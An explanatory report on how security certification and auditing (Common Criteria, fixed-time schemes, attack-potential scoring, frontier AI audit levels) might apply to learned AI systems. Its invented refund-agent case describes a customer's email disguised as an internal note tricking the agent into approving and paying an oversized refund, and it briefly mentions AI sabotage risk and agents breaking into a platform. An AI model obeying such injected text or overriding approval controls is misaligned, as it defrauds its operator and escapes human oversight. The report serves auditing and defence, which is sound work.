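# Certifying learned AI systems against threat models: scoped audits, time budgets and formal proof

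## What it means to certify a system against a threat model

In security certification, an independent body examines a product and confirms in writing that it has certain security properties. Buyers of a payment terminal or an office server can rarely judge those properties themselves. Public agencies had offered such certification for more than three decades by 2022, according to *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products*, a joint brochure of the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI. The main international standard is Common Criteria (2022), which grew out of separate European, American and Canadian criteria in the 1990s.

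Those rules developed around products whose behaviour programmers had written down. A learned system's behaviour comes instead from numerical weights set by training on data. People disagree about whether anyone can certify such a system, and on what evidence.

### The form of a certificate

On 8 September 2025 the German agency BSI certified BlackBerry Unified Endpoint Management Server, a program organisations use to manage their phones and tablets. The certificate covers only version 12.21.1, in the configuration the evaluators examined (BSI, 2025). Every certificate of this kind is a claim that one version of a system, in one configuration, has a stated property against a stated adversary, based on stated evidence.

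A certificate applies only to the target of evaluation, which is a specific version of a product in a specific configuration. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for v1.0 does not apply to v1.0.1, although a separate procedure exists for extending it. Configuration matters because some settings would make a product fail the requirements. An operating system, for example, may allow many kinds of external connection or very few, so the instructions for the certified product may permit only one configuration. The target can also be part of a product, such as a chip's cryptographic co-processor, as long as nobody presents the result as an evaluation of the whole product.

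The property is a list of things the product must do. On the BlackBerry server, staff can do almost nothing before they log in, apart from choosing a language or requesting a new password. The server signs each policy it sends to a phone, and the server and phone must prove their identities to each other over an encrypted channel. Anything not on the list is out of scope. For instance, BSI did not rate the algorithms the server uses for encryption and decryption.

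A threat model states what needs protection, against whom or what, and which abilities and access the adversary has. Common Criteria defines each threat by an agent, an adverse action and an asset. One example in the standard is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to copy confidential files from a company network. Accidents also count as agents. Alongside threats, Common Criteria includes assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that users will not write down their passwords. Evaluators may object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, but otherwise they treat it as true without testing it.

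The standard also has no procedure for choosing the right list of threats. It takes the list as given, with a note that the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the list's quality. A certificate can therefore be entirely correct but of little use to a buyer whose likely attackers are not on the list.

Assurance is the degree of justified confidence in a certificate's claim, and it depends on the evidence. Evaluators can test the product, study its design and source code, and inspect the physical security of the site where developers build it. Common Criteria sorts this work into seven predefined levels. The BlackBerry server met the fourth level, plus an additional requirement on repairing flaws. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it has more security features.

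A buyer can rely on a pass only if the threats in the document match the buyer's own, the buyer's premises and staff satisfy the assumptions, and the buyer has installed and configured the product as instructed. The introduction to the current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), states that the fact that a product has been evaluated is meaningful only in the context of the properties that evaluators examined and the methods they used.

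Certificates also become outdated, because attack methods evolve while the certified version stays the same. BSI's certificate for the BlackBerry server therefore expires on 7 September 2030. For customers who need up-to-date results, BSI recommends regular re-assessment, for example once a year, and it reserves the right to revoke the certificate if an exploitable vulnerability is found. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up a common EU scheme based on Common Criteria, also limits certificates to five years. Under an amendment on EUR-Lex, the certification body should withdraw an unchanged product's certificate if the threats around the product change and it fails a re-assessment.

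### The applicant, the laboratory and the certification body

A certification involves three parties. In the BlackBerry case, the applicant was BlackBerry, the laboratory was atsec information security, and the certification body was BSI.

The applicant starts the procedure, prepares the documents and commissions the laboratory. The laboratory plans its tests and checks the applicant's security claims. Its staff also try to break or bypass the security features, acting as an attacker with predefined skills and resources. Some schemes give them a fixed number of days for all of this. They then report to the certification body and recommend a decision. The certification body reviews the report, makes the decision and supervises the laboratories so that they apply the rules consistently. According to ANSSI and BSI, trust in a certificate depends on the issuer's competence and impartiality, and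 the division of labour is meant to secure both. The European Commission therefore ruled out self-assessment in the EU scheme and required testers and certifiers to be independent of each other.

The applicant nevertheless has a great deal of influence, because it supplies the security target, the document that fixes the scope. The security target describes the product, the threats, the assumptions and the requirements. Before and during the evaluation, it serves as the agreement between developer and evaluator on what to examine. Afterwards, a buyer can read it to learn what the evaluator examined.

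So the party with the most to gain from a certificate drafts the claim that it confirms. This is reasonable, because a laboratory needs a definite claim to test, rather than whether a product is "secure" in general, and the manufacturer knows the product best. Evaluators also assess the security target itself before they turn to the product, and in the EU scheme the certification body must judge whether the level of assurance suits the risk of the intended use. Customers or governments can also write a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole type of product, and ask manufacturers to conform to it. BlackBerry's server conforms to one for servers that manage mobile devices.

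These checks leave the applicant considerable freedom. If someone finds a vulnerability after certification, under Common Criteria the developer can either repair the product or change the security target so that the vulnerability falls outside its scope. Either change may invalidate the old results, but the second leaves the product as weak as before. The EU scheme at least makes a reduction in scope visible, because the certification body must withdraw the old certificate and issue a new one.

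A product certificate also depends on the trustworthiness of the developer's and manufacturer's staff. BSI's *Certification of products* describes this as a prerequisite for certification that the agency cannot verify.

### What changes when the behaviour is learned

To learn how an ordinary program handles an oversized payment, an evaluator can look for the line of code that deals with it. Most of a learned system's source code consists of instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers. The evaluator cannot look up a line that deals with a lying customer, because the system's behaviour depends on what those numbers are.

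This undermines a common measure of thorough testing called coverage, which is how much of a program's logic the tests have exercised. A simple way to measure it is to count the lines that ran. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that a single pass through most modern models will probably run every line of the program. A tester could therefore reach full coverage with one input while exercising almost nothing of what the model learned.

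To find a better count, researchers proposed counting the neurons (the small computing units of a network) whose activity rises above a threshold. This does not always capture the learned logic, which lies in complex arrangements of many neurons. A later proposal compared the activity of whole layers from one input to the next. Papernot wrote that finding the right unit of measurement was still future work.

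Defining the relevant inputs is also difficult. A date field accepts dates, and a tester can list the awkward ones. For a system that classifies photographs, a range of pixel values defines all possible images, but most of those are meaningless noise. Nobody has a definition of the natural images among them, and people use machine learning partly to find that set.

Papernot gives the example of a medical insurer's model that sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of a patient whose only complaint is nearsightedness, the model must still choose one of the three. Even a perfectly trained model would have no right answer available. Developers normally train a model on the assumption that later inputs will resemble the training data, but an adversary looks for inputs that do not. When the input is free text from the public, as in email,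 the adversary can send any text.

However, an AI product's login page, database and money-transfer routine are usually written as ordinary code rather than learned, and evaluators can examine them as they would any other software.

### Testing and proof

Testing and proof are the two basic ways to find out whether a system has a property. Testing means running the system on a sample of inputs and looking at the outputs. Proof means reasoning about all the inputs at once, usually without running the system.

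Let *X* be the set of inputs in scope, *f(x)* the system's output for input *x*, and *P* the required property. A tester chooses inputs *x₁, …, xₙ* and checks whether each output *f(xᵢ)* satisfies *P*. A proof establishes that *f(x)* satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*. One failed test refutes that general claim. Passing all *n* tests shows only that those *n* outputs satisfy *P*, and any statement about the rest of *X* is an inference from the sample.

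Test results can be a good guide to how a system will behave in ordinary use, because testers can choose inputs that resemble what real users send. They are not a good guide when an adversary chooses the inputs. If a system goes wrong on one message in ten million, honest customers may never notice, but an attacker who finds that message can send it every day. Papernot therefore argued that security needs worst-case guarantees, which requires moving from testing towards proof.

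Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification, a precise statement of the required property, for every input covered. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes what these methods can and cannot guarantee. All of them must be sound, meaning that any property a tool establishes holds in the program's actual runs. A complete method also never rejects a program that has the property. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, rules out a tool that decides correctness precisely for every program, so the designer must give up full automation, restrict the kinds of program the tool handles, or give up completeness.

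Many designers give up completeness. Suppose a tool cannot track a quantity exactly and treats it as any number between 0 and 500. If the property holds for all of those numbers, it holds for the real program, whose values lie in that range. If it fails for some of them, the tool raises an alarm, which may be false.

Aviation shows what the approach can achieve. Makers of aircraft software traditionally relied on massive test campaigns and reviews, which took up more than half of development costs. In the 2010s, a revision of the industry's software standard allowed certification by formal methods. Engineers now use a tool called Astrée to establish that programs of a few million lines are free of run-time errors such as invalid memory accesses, with very few false alarms.

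Proofs also have a scope. Some tools model arithmetic as exact, although the real machine rounds, and others rely on conditions that someone must check separately. Urban and Miné insist that toolmakers state such limits openly. They also report that the established methods, which aviation depends on, apply only to software that is not machine-learned, and that research on proofs for neural networks was still young when they wrote.

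### A refund agent

One invented example will serve from here on. An online shop runs an AI agent, a language model connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. The agent reads customers' email, answers it and issues refunds. The shop has set two requirements:

- no refund above 200 euros without human approval;
- never mislead a customer.

The first is easy to state exactly, and the second is not.

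A certificate for this agent would have the same form as BlackBerry's. The version and configuration would have to cover the model's weights, the shop's written instructions to the model, the software the agent uses to pay out money, and any input or output filters. The adversary might be a customer who can send any email but has no access to the shop's systems. Opinions differ on what evidence would be sufficient.

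An audit is an examination by an independent party that reports how far stated claims or standards are met. Supporters of fixed-scope audits want experts to test this one version of the agent against an agreed list of threats for an agreed number of days, so that the shop knows exactly what it is paying for and relying on. Supporters of company-wide, continuing audits want the examiners to look at the whole organisation that builds the model, including its staff and internal systems, and to keep looking after the product is on sale. Supporters of formal proof want a mathematical guarantee that holds for every email a customer could write, because an attacker needs only one that the testers did not try. Sceptics hold that none of these methods can certify the open-ended part of the agent's behaviour, because neither the inputs nor the requirement has an exact description.

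## The case for a fixed scope and a fixed number of days

The shop wants an outside examination of its refund agent before the agent answers real customers, and its budget is limited. The main argument for a fixed scope is that any examination the shop can afford will leave something out, and if the examiner puts the limits in writing beforehand, the shop can see what is missing and decide whether to accept the risk. An examination without an agreed end still stops somewhere, often when the money runs out, but its readers have a harder time finding out where.

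The other arguments are practical. A manufacturer that knows the number of days can estimate the price and finishing date before committing. The paperwork is light, so more effort can go into real attacks on the product. If laboratories follow the same rules and rate attacks on the same scale, buyers can compare products. France and Germany already run schemes with a fixed scope and number of days, and their experience supports some of these claims better than others.

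### CSPN and BSZ

ANSSI introduced the *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (CSPN, "first-level security certification") just over ten years before 2022. BSI followed in 2021 with the *Beschleunigte Sicherheitszertifizierung* (BSZ, "accelerated security certification"), which uses the same method. According to ANSSI and BSI, the French agency wanted to make it easier for manufacturers to enter certification by reducing preparation and focusing tests on the parts that contribute most to a product's security claims.

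The applicant first writes a security target of about 10 pages, mainly on the product's operating environment and its security features. A full Common Criteria evaluation can require far more. For example, ISO/IEC's sample checklist for visits to developers includes whether the fence around the site is high enough. For the refund agent, 10 pages would be enough to identify the model and the payment software, reproduce the shop's instructions to the model, state the two requirements and record the assumption that customers cannot log in to the shop's systems.

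The laboratory and the certification body then check that the product suits the scheme and agree on a time budget of 15 to 60 person-days, based on the product's complexity, its range of features and the strength of the expected attacker. Two evaluators would use up 30 person-days in three working weeks. ANSSI and BSI name only the laboratory and the certification body as parties to this agreement, which is a useful safeguard because the manufacturer commissions the laboratory and might prefer a shorter test.

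During the evaluation, the laboratory works largely alone, with minimal communication between the parties, and the manufacturer may not change the product. If the manufacturer could fix each flaw as the testers found it, the schedule would slip and the early results would apply to an outdated version.

Even 60 days are too few to examine everything, so the testers sample according to risk. They concentrate on the features that are most critical, most prone to error or most exposed to attackers, and they revise the test plan as results come in. On the refund agent, they would probably start with the payment software, which is critical, and the handling of incoming email, which is exposed. Suppose that on the third day the agent mistakes a customer's message for an internal note from the shop's accounts department. The testers could drop half their remaining plan and spend the time on forged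 notes, whereas with a fixed list of tests they would have to record the result and move on.

A budget of 25 days means little unless we know how skilled the testers are. Both agencies therefore rely on experienced security experts and penetration testers (specialists who attack a product with its owner's consent), and the certification body checks the evaluators' qualifications. A pass also doesn't establish how rare a failure would have to be for the testers to miss it in the time they had.

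The claim that results are comparable applies to these two schemes. In June 2022 the two agencies agreed to recognise each other's certificates, initially for two years and with exemptions, such as where special national rules apply. Other European countries had their own fixed-time schemes by then. ANSSI and BSI acknowledge that these schemes differ in key aspects and partly address different levels of assurance, so buyers cannot readily compare the certificates.

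### The European standard and its amendment

To give these schemes a common basis, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 17640 on 21 October 2022. The standard sets out a method for evaluating products within a time set at the start. Experts from the French, German, Spanish and Dutch schemes contributed, and CEN-CENELEC (2022) describes it as compatible with all four. It is also the first standard designed to meet the requirements of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, under which the EU sets up certification schemes valid in every member state. EN 17640 provides evaluation tasks for each of the Act's three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high).

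EN 17640 lets the designers of a scheme choose which parts of it to use. This makes the standard easy to adopt but weakens the argument from comparability, since two schemes can both follow it and still test differently. It also allows self-assessment where appropriate, which the EU's Common Criteria scheme rules out. A buyer therefore needs to know which scheme issued a certificate, at which level, and who did the assessment.

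In October 2025 the standards bodies circulated a draft amendment on composition, meaning the evaluation of a product that contains parts which somebody has already evaluated. As the text in CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026) sets out, the second laboratory can reuse the earlier results if it receives two kinds of document:

- guidelines from the part's developer, covering how to integrate the part so that its security features are active, how to use its interfaces securely, and which surroundings it assumes;
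- a report from the earlier evaluation, covering which tests the evaluators ran, with what intention, means and depth, what they observed, and what someone still has to test on the combined product.

The second laboratory checks these documents and then tests the security features that depend on the built-in part.

The amendment has moved beyond the proposal stage, and the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026), lists the amended standard as valid from 15 July 2026. The entry's scope statement refers to ICT products in general and does not distinguish programmed from learned behaviour.

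Composition would suit the economics of AI products. The shop in the example would probably buy access to a language model that thousands of other businesses also use. One laboratory could examine the model thoroughly, and each business would pay only for tests of its own instructions, filters and payment software. The guidelines would be difficult to write, however. The developer of an encryption chip can list the commands it accepts and explain how to use each one securely, but a language model accepts any text, so its developer has no such list to give. The amendment notes that composite evaluation does not suit every product, and it lets each scheme decide which component certificates count as evidence.

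### How evaluators put a price on an attack

Matching a time budget to the expected attacker requires a way to measure attackers. Common Criteria uses attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack needs. The higher the score, the fewer people can carry out the attack. In the final draft of the 2022 edition of the evaluation method, ISO/IEC builds the score from five factors.

| Factor | Points |
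|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible |
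| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the completed attack. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. Restricted knowledge is what the developer shares with other firms under a confidentiality agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge.

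The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product, how many copies the attack uses up, and the risk of detection. Access is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred. There is no window if, for example, the owner changes a key every week and the attack needs two weeks. Standard equipment includes anything an attacker can download. Hundreds of linked PCs count as specialised equipment. Bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted in distribution or very expensive.

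The evaluators list the possible attacks, score each one on paper and, where necessary, test it to check the analysis. They then compare the score of every attack that worked with the level of resistance the applicant claimed. Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability assessment, and the applicant fails if even one working attack takes too little effort for the claimed level.

| Score of a working attack | Attack potential it requires | Levels the product can still pass |
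|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

A product can thus pass even if the evaluators know how to break it. ISO/IEC calls such a weakness a residual vulnerability, which an attacker of the assumed strength cannot exploit in the intended environment. Supporters of the bounded audit see this as a strength of the method. A laboratory can find evidence that breaking a product takes at least a given effort, whereas few people would believe a certificate that promised an unbreakable one.

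ISO/IEC works through the example of a terminal that users unlock with a number of four to six digits. The system rejects repeated digits and runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case the user chooses only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after excluding the 14 rising or falling runs. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt, but the count of failures resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge can do this, so the attack scores 1 point and the product fails despite the lock and the ban on easy numbers.

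The numbers in the tables are conventions. ISO/IEC states that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the type of technology. One factor can also substitute for another, since an expert needs less time than a beginner, and in such cases evaluators use the combination with the lower total score. Several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may together allow an easy attack if exploiting one makes the next easier to exploit. Motivation is not scored separately, because it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from it. The scale does let two laboratories that disagree about an attack at least find the factor on which they disagree.

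### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method gives each attack a single score, which specialists in smartcards (the chips in bank cards and passports) found too coarse. Discovering how to extract a key from a card may take months and an expensive laboratory, but once the discoverer publishes a script, others can follow it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, therefore has evaluators score identification (finding the attack and showing that it works) separately from exploitation (repeating it on another card using the script), then add the two scores.

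Less than a week of work adds 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation, and more than a month adds 5 and 8. Time counts for more in exploitation because a slow attack hinders everyone who tries to repeat it. If the discoverer extracts a master key that all the cards share, exploitation normally adds no points. ENISA assumes that the discoverer passes on everything to later attackers, and admits that this is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. The rating bands are also higher than in the general method. A card gets no rating if any working attack scores 15 or less, and resistance to attackers with high potential starts at 31 points.

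ENISA expects the tests on a new chip to take about three person-months at the highest level of vulnerability assessment, and it considers an evaluator unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Criminals can take longer, so the guidance separates the time the evaluator spent from the time the attack would take. If the measurements support it, evaluators may extrapolate and award the points for an attack of more than four months, which are 6 for identification and 10 for exploitation. They must explain how the required time grows and give their reasoning, and ENISA explicitly excludes intuition and lucky success as grounds. A developer who disputes a well-founded extrapolation can force extra tests, which do not come out of the original budget.

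Laboratories can also save time through privileged access. A developer may lend them cards with a known key, so that they can stop after recovering part of it and estimate how long the rest would take. Or it may supply cards that run test programs without the usual countermeasures, so that they can find weak spots there and then target them on the real product. The laboratories then score the attack twice, once as they carried it out, with extra points for the special cards, and once as an outsider would have to do it. The lower total normally counts.

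Giving testers extra access is perhaps the best answer to the complaint that real attackers have more time than auditors. A developer could lend the testers a refund agent with its filters switched off, and twenty days with it might reveal more than months of sending ordinary emails to the filtered version. Extrapolating from a partial attack is harder for a language model than for a cryptographic key. An evaluator who has recovered part of a key can often calculate how many more measurements the rest requires. A similar estimate for a language model would first require an established relation, for instance between the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

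Version 2 of the smartcard guidance now applies within the EU scheme, subject to any transition rules. Its PDF, dated February 2025, carries an outdated notice that it is a draft and is not binding until the Commission adds it to the regulation on the scheme. The Commission amended that regulation on 8 December 2025 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), and the recitals on EUR-Lex include the smartcard guidance among the documents due for an update. ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), now lists version 2 as the applicable version, dated 16 December 2025, and has moved the previous version to the archive.

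### An illustrative score for the refund agent

Suppose the agent itself fills in the field that records a manager's approval. A customer wants a 900-euro refund for an item that cost 30 euros. For three weeks he sends the agent differently worded emails from several accounts, until one formatted like an internal note leads the agent to enter an approval and pay him. The table scores this invented attack under both methods. It uses the smartcard points only to show the effect of scoring discovery and repetition separately, as they were not designed for online services.

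| Factor | Assumption | General method | Smartcards: finding | Smartcards: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | three weeks to find, minutes to repeat | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | proficient to find, layman to repeat | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge | public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | three weeks on the live agent, one copy | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | an ordinary computer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 11 | 6 | 2 |

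The attack scores 11 points, so it requires Enhanced-Basic potential. The agent could pass the two lowest levels of vulnerability assessment but would fail the other three. On the smartcard scale the total is 8, too low for any rating, because repeating the attack takes almost no effort.

If the customer posts his email on a forum, the next attacker needs only a few minutes and no skill or inside knowledge. The general score then falls to 0 or 1, although the agent hasn't changed. A smartcard's score can fall in the same way, but the next attacker may still need a laboratory. Under ENISA's rule for the general problem, the certification body sets a date after which evaluators stop awarding points for the development of a new type of attack. For an agent that anyone can email, that date might arrive within days.

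Equipment is the easiest factor to rate. ENISA uses purchase prices as a guide for smartcards, with standard equipment costing up to 10,000 euros and bespoke equipment more than 200,000. A similar rule could cover rented computing power.

The time an attack takes is hard to rate because it depends so much on luck. Another customer might have found the same wording on the first day or not in a year, and an email that works once in fifty attempts is good enough for an attacker who can send fifty. ISO/IEC leaves unlikely chance events out of the basic model but lets evaluators argue for a different rating because of them. The attacker can also have another language model write thousands of variants, and the evaluators would then have to decide whether that language model replaces time, skill or both.

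The definitions of expertise refer to familiarity with algorithms, protocols and a product's security behaviour. The customer in the example may know nothing about these but be good at imitating office prose. One evaluator might call him a layman and another a proficient person, a difference of 3 points. Here the layman rating would move the attack from Enhanced-Basic down to Basic, and the agent would fail at every level.

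Awarding points for knowledge of the product assumes that secret design documents would help an attacker and that the developer can keep them secret. Even the developer of a learned system cannot look up how the model will treat a forged note. The weights are the nearest thing to a design. If they are public, the attacker can practise on a private copy for months without the shop seeing it, so the points for access disappear too.

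Other businesses may also offer agents built on the same model, some with weaker filters. In the smartcard guidance, these are "sibling products", meaning products on the open market that share features with the certified product but have fewer countermeasures or more functions. Evaluators must take account of them when deciding how much credit the developer deserves for keeping its special test cards under control. A chip manufacturer can supply an analysis of its own range, but the shop has no list of every service that runs on its supplier's model.

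Scoring would still be useful, because the evaluators would have to write down their assumptions. The shop could see from the example that its safety depends mainly on the three weeks and on the chance that its staff notice a stream of odd emails. It could then remove the agent's control over the approval field, which would stop this attack regardless of the score.

### Putting the limits in writing

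An honest report of a bounded audit has to state the bounds accurately, and certification schemes have developed fairly exact wording for them. BSI's remark that it did not rate the encryption algorithms in the BlackBerry server follows from a general ISO/IEC rule that excludes attacks on weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm from the vulnerability assessment. Evaluators check only whether the developer has implemented the algorithm correctly. If they estimate the effort of an attack instead of carrying it out in full, they must record the estimate and their reasons in the technical report. The result is also worded with a limit. The product resists attackers up to a stated potential, and attacks that require more potential may still succeed.

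Some schemes publish the attacks as well. PSA Certified (2024), a fixed-time laboratory scheme for the security component in chips for connected devices, issues a protection profile, a description of the evaluation method and a separate document on the attacks in scope. The scheme is aimed at devices that need protection against software attacks that work at scale. A buyer worried about physical tampering can check beforehand whether the tests for a given level include it. An equivalent list for AI agents might include forged internal notes, instructions hidden in attachments and long conversations that gradually overcome a refusal. The list would need frequent revision, and the certificate would have to name the edition the testers used.

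Exact limits also help regulators. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for a whole product over its entire life, and a manufacturer can use a certificate from the EU's Common Criteria scheme to claim a presumption that the product conforms. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025) points out that the certificate may cover only part of the product. The manufacturer must then compare the two scopes and close any gap with a new or updated security target or protection profile, or give up the presumption. It can make that comparison only because the certificate has a written scope. If the shop held a certificate for its payment software alone, the comparison would show that nobody had examined the language model.

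## The case for company-wide and continuing audits

The shop's refund agent runs on a model that another company developed. That developer can release a new version, loosen a filter or overrule its own safety staff, and testing the agent in a single month may reveal none of this. Some people therefore want auditors to examine the developer itself and to keep auditing after the product goes on sale.

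Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this case in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They write about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and the companies that develop it. They object that developers have a large say in when outsiders assess their systems and in what those outsiders examine and publish. The two sides usually negotiate a confidential contract for each assessment. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes get only days. They also need the developer's goodwill to see the next model, so they may feel pressure to soften a finding even if nobody asks them to.

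The French and German schemes place a public certification body between a developer and its evaluators, but no such body existed for AI when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

### Examining the developer

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes decisions about safety. Tests of the public product would miss harm that a model can do before any customer has access to it, for example if a thief copies it or staff use an unrestricted version internally.

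They also want auditors to be able to widen their scope. Suppose the auditors sample the developer's release records and find that the safety team approved one model the day after it went on sale. Testers under a fixed-time scheme can change their test plan, but only within the agreed target of evaluation. Company-wide auditors could interview the people involved and ask which other models went on sale before they were approved. The auditors would choose their own tests and criteria. If the company refused access without a good reason, they would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

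Auditors would then continue to examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would monitor the parts that change fastest, such as filters and settings. The proposed answer to configuration drift is to list the conditions each conclusion depends on and let the conclusion lapse when one of them changes.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give another reason to look beyond the model. They studied internal audit, in which a team inside the company checks its controls and reports to the board. They rate findings about a model's behaviour as quick to become outdated, because people keep inventing new attacks. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and findings about governance last longest and cost least. These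 ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The findings that last longest are also the least direct, since a well-run safety committee is weak evidence of how a model will treat a forged note from the accounts department.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a company could range from a short visit to permanent supervision. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an outsider can have in the auditor's conclusion. As in Common Criteria, a high level means that the examination was thorough and does not imply that the company is safe.

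The levels differ partly in how much of the model auditors can see. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access also shows them part of how the model works, such as its written reasoning or some of its internal activity. White-box access covers the weights, the full internal activity and the network's architecture.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Main methods | Readiness as estimated in January 2026 |
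|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly black-box, for several versions, with filters on or off; written statements by the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some attacks, a review of documents, interviews with key staff | Possible now |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Grey-box for key systems; sample logs, records of computing use, safety documents, past incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests, extensive attacks, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
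| 3: high | Several years | White-box for all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment soon |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the monitoring itself | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

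The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, auditors look for mistakes and assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. A level 2 audit should catch careless safety work and a company that reports only its favourable test results. A level 3 audit should expose most concealment, and a level 4 audit should withstand a rich and determined cheat. Brundage and colleagues envisage uses for level 4 such as checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They give no absolute guarantee even at that level, because someone might invent an evasion that the designers had not thought of.

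Level 1 is close to the fixed-scope audit because it covers one system over a limited period. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call it an audit, but they describe it as the peak of current practice. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. One of their early examples of level 1 is a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude models might sabotage people's work.

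The forecast period for level 2 has ended. No audit published by early November 2026 appears to be labelled level 2, although METR has since obtained access at Anthropic that meets part of the description.

### From evidence to a conclusion

The names of the levels come from accounting, where an engagement gives either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, accountants mainly question the managers and look for inconsistent figures, then report that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. For reasonable assurance, they also test the company's controls, trace individual transactions and ask outsiders such as banks to confirm balances. They can then give a positive opinion that the accounts present a fair picture. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because a competent audit can miss a well-hidden fraud.

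An auditor of the refund agent could offer limited assurance by writing, "In twenty days we found no email that made the agent mislead a customer." To give a positive opinion that the agent does not mislead customers, the auditor would need evidence for that claim as well as an absence of evidence against it.

The sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* differ by audit level. After a level 1 audit, the auditors state that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After a level 2 audit, they state that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. The second conclusion is firmer, but it covers what the company did rather than what the model can do. Company-wide auditors can give positive opinions partly because a procedure is easier to check than a model's behaviour. A buyer who needs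 to know about the behaviour still needs to ask whether the procedure was a good one.

A safety case supplies that connection. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and engineers use such arguments in fields like aviation and nuclear power. For the claim that the agent never pays out more than 200 euros without human approval, the argument might run as follows:

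- The agent can send money only through the payment software. The evidence is a list of its permissions.
- The payment software rejects larger refunds unless a member of staff has approved them. The evidence is a review of the code, with tests.
- The agent cannot use a staff account. The evidence is the account settings and a series of failed attacks.
- The system now in use is the one that the auditors examined. The evidence is a set of deployment records.

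Auditors can check each piece of evidence and then ask whether the four statements together support the claim. They may also discover that a statement is false. For example, an employee might mention in an interview that the marketing department lets the agent issue cash vouchers through a separate program. That would make the first statement false, even though all the tests of the payment software were sound. Auditors confined to that software would have had no reason to talk to the marketing department.

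At level 2, auditors check most or all of the developer's safety case, and at level 3 they check every important part directly. Because the developer writes the safety case, the auditors' main worry is what it omits, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Somebody can switch off a safety feature, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave hardly any trace. Brundage and colleagues would like researchers to develop a safety case for a whole company, but that work is at an early stage.

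### Cost and secrecy

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Some of the money pays for computing. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that one METR investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units developers use to charge for a model. The investigation looked at how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

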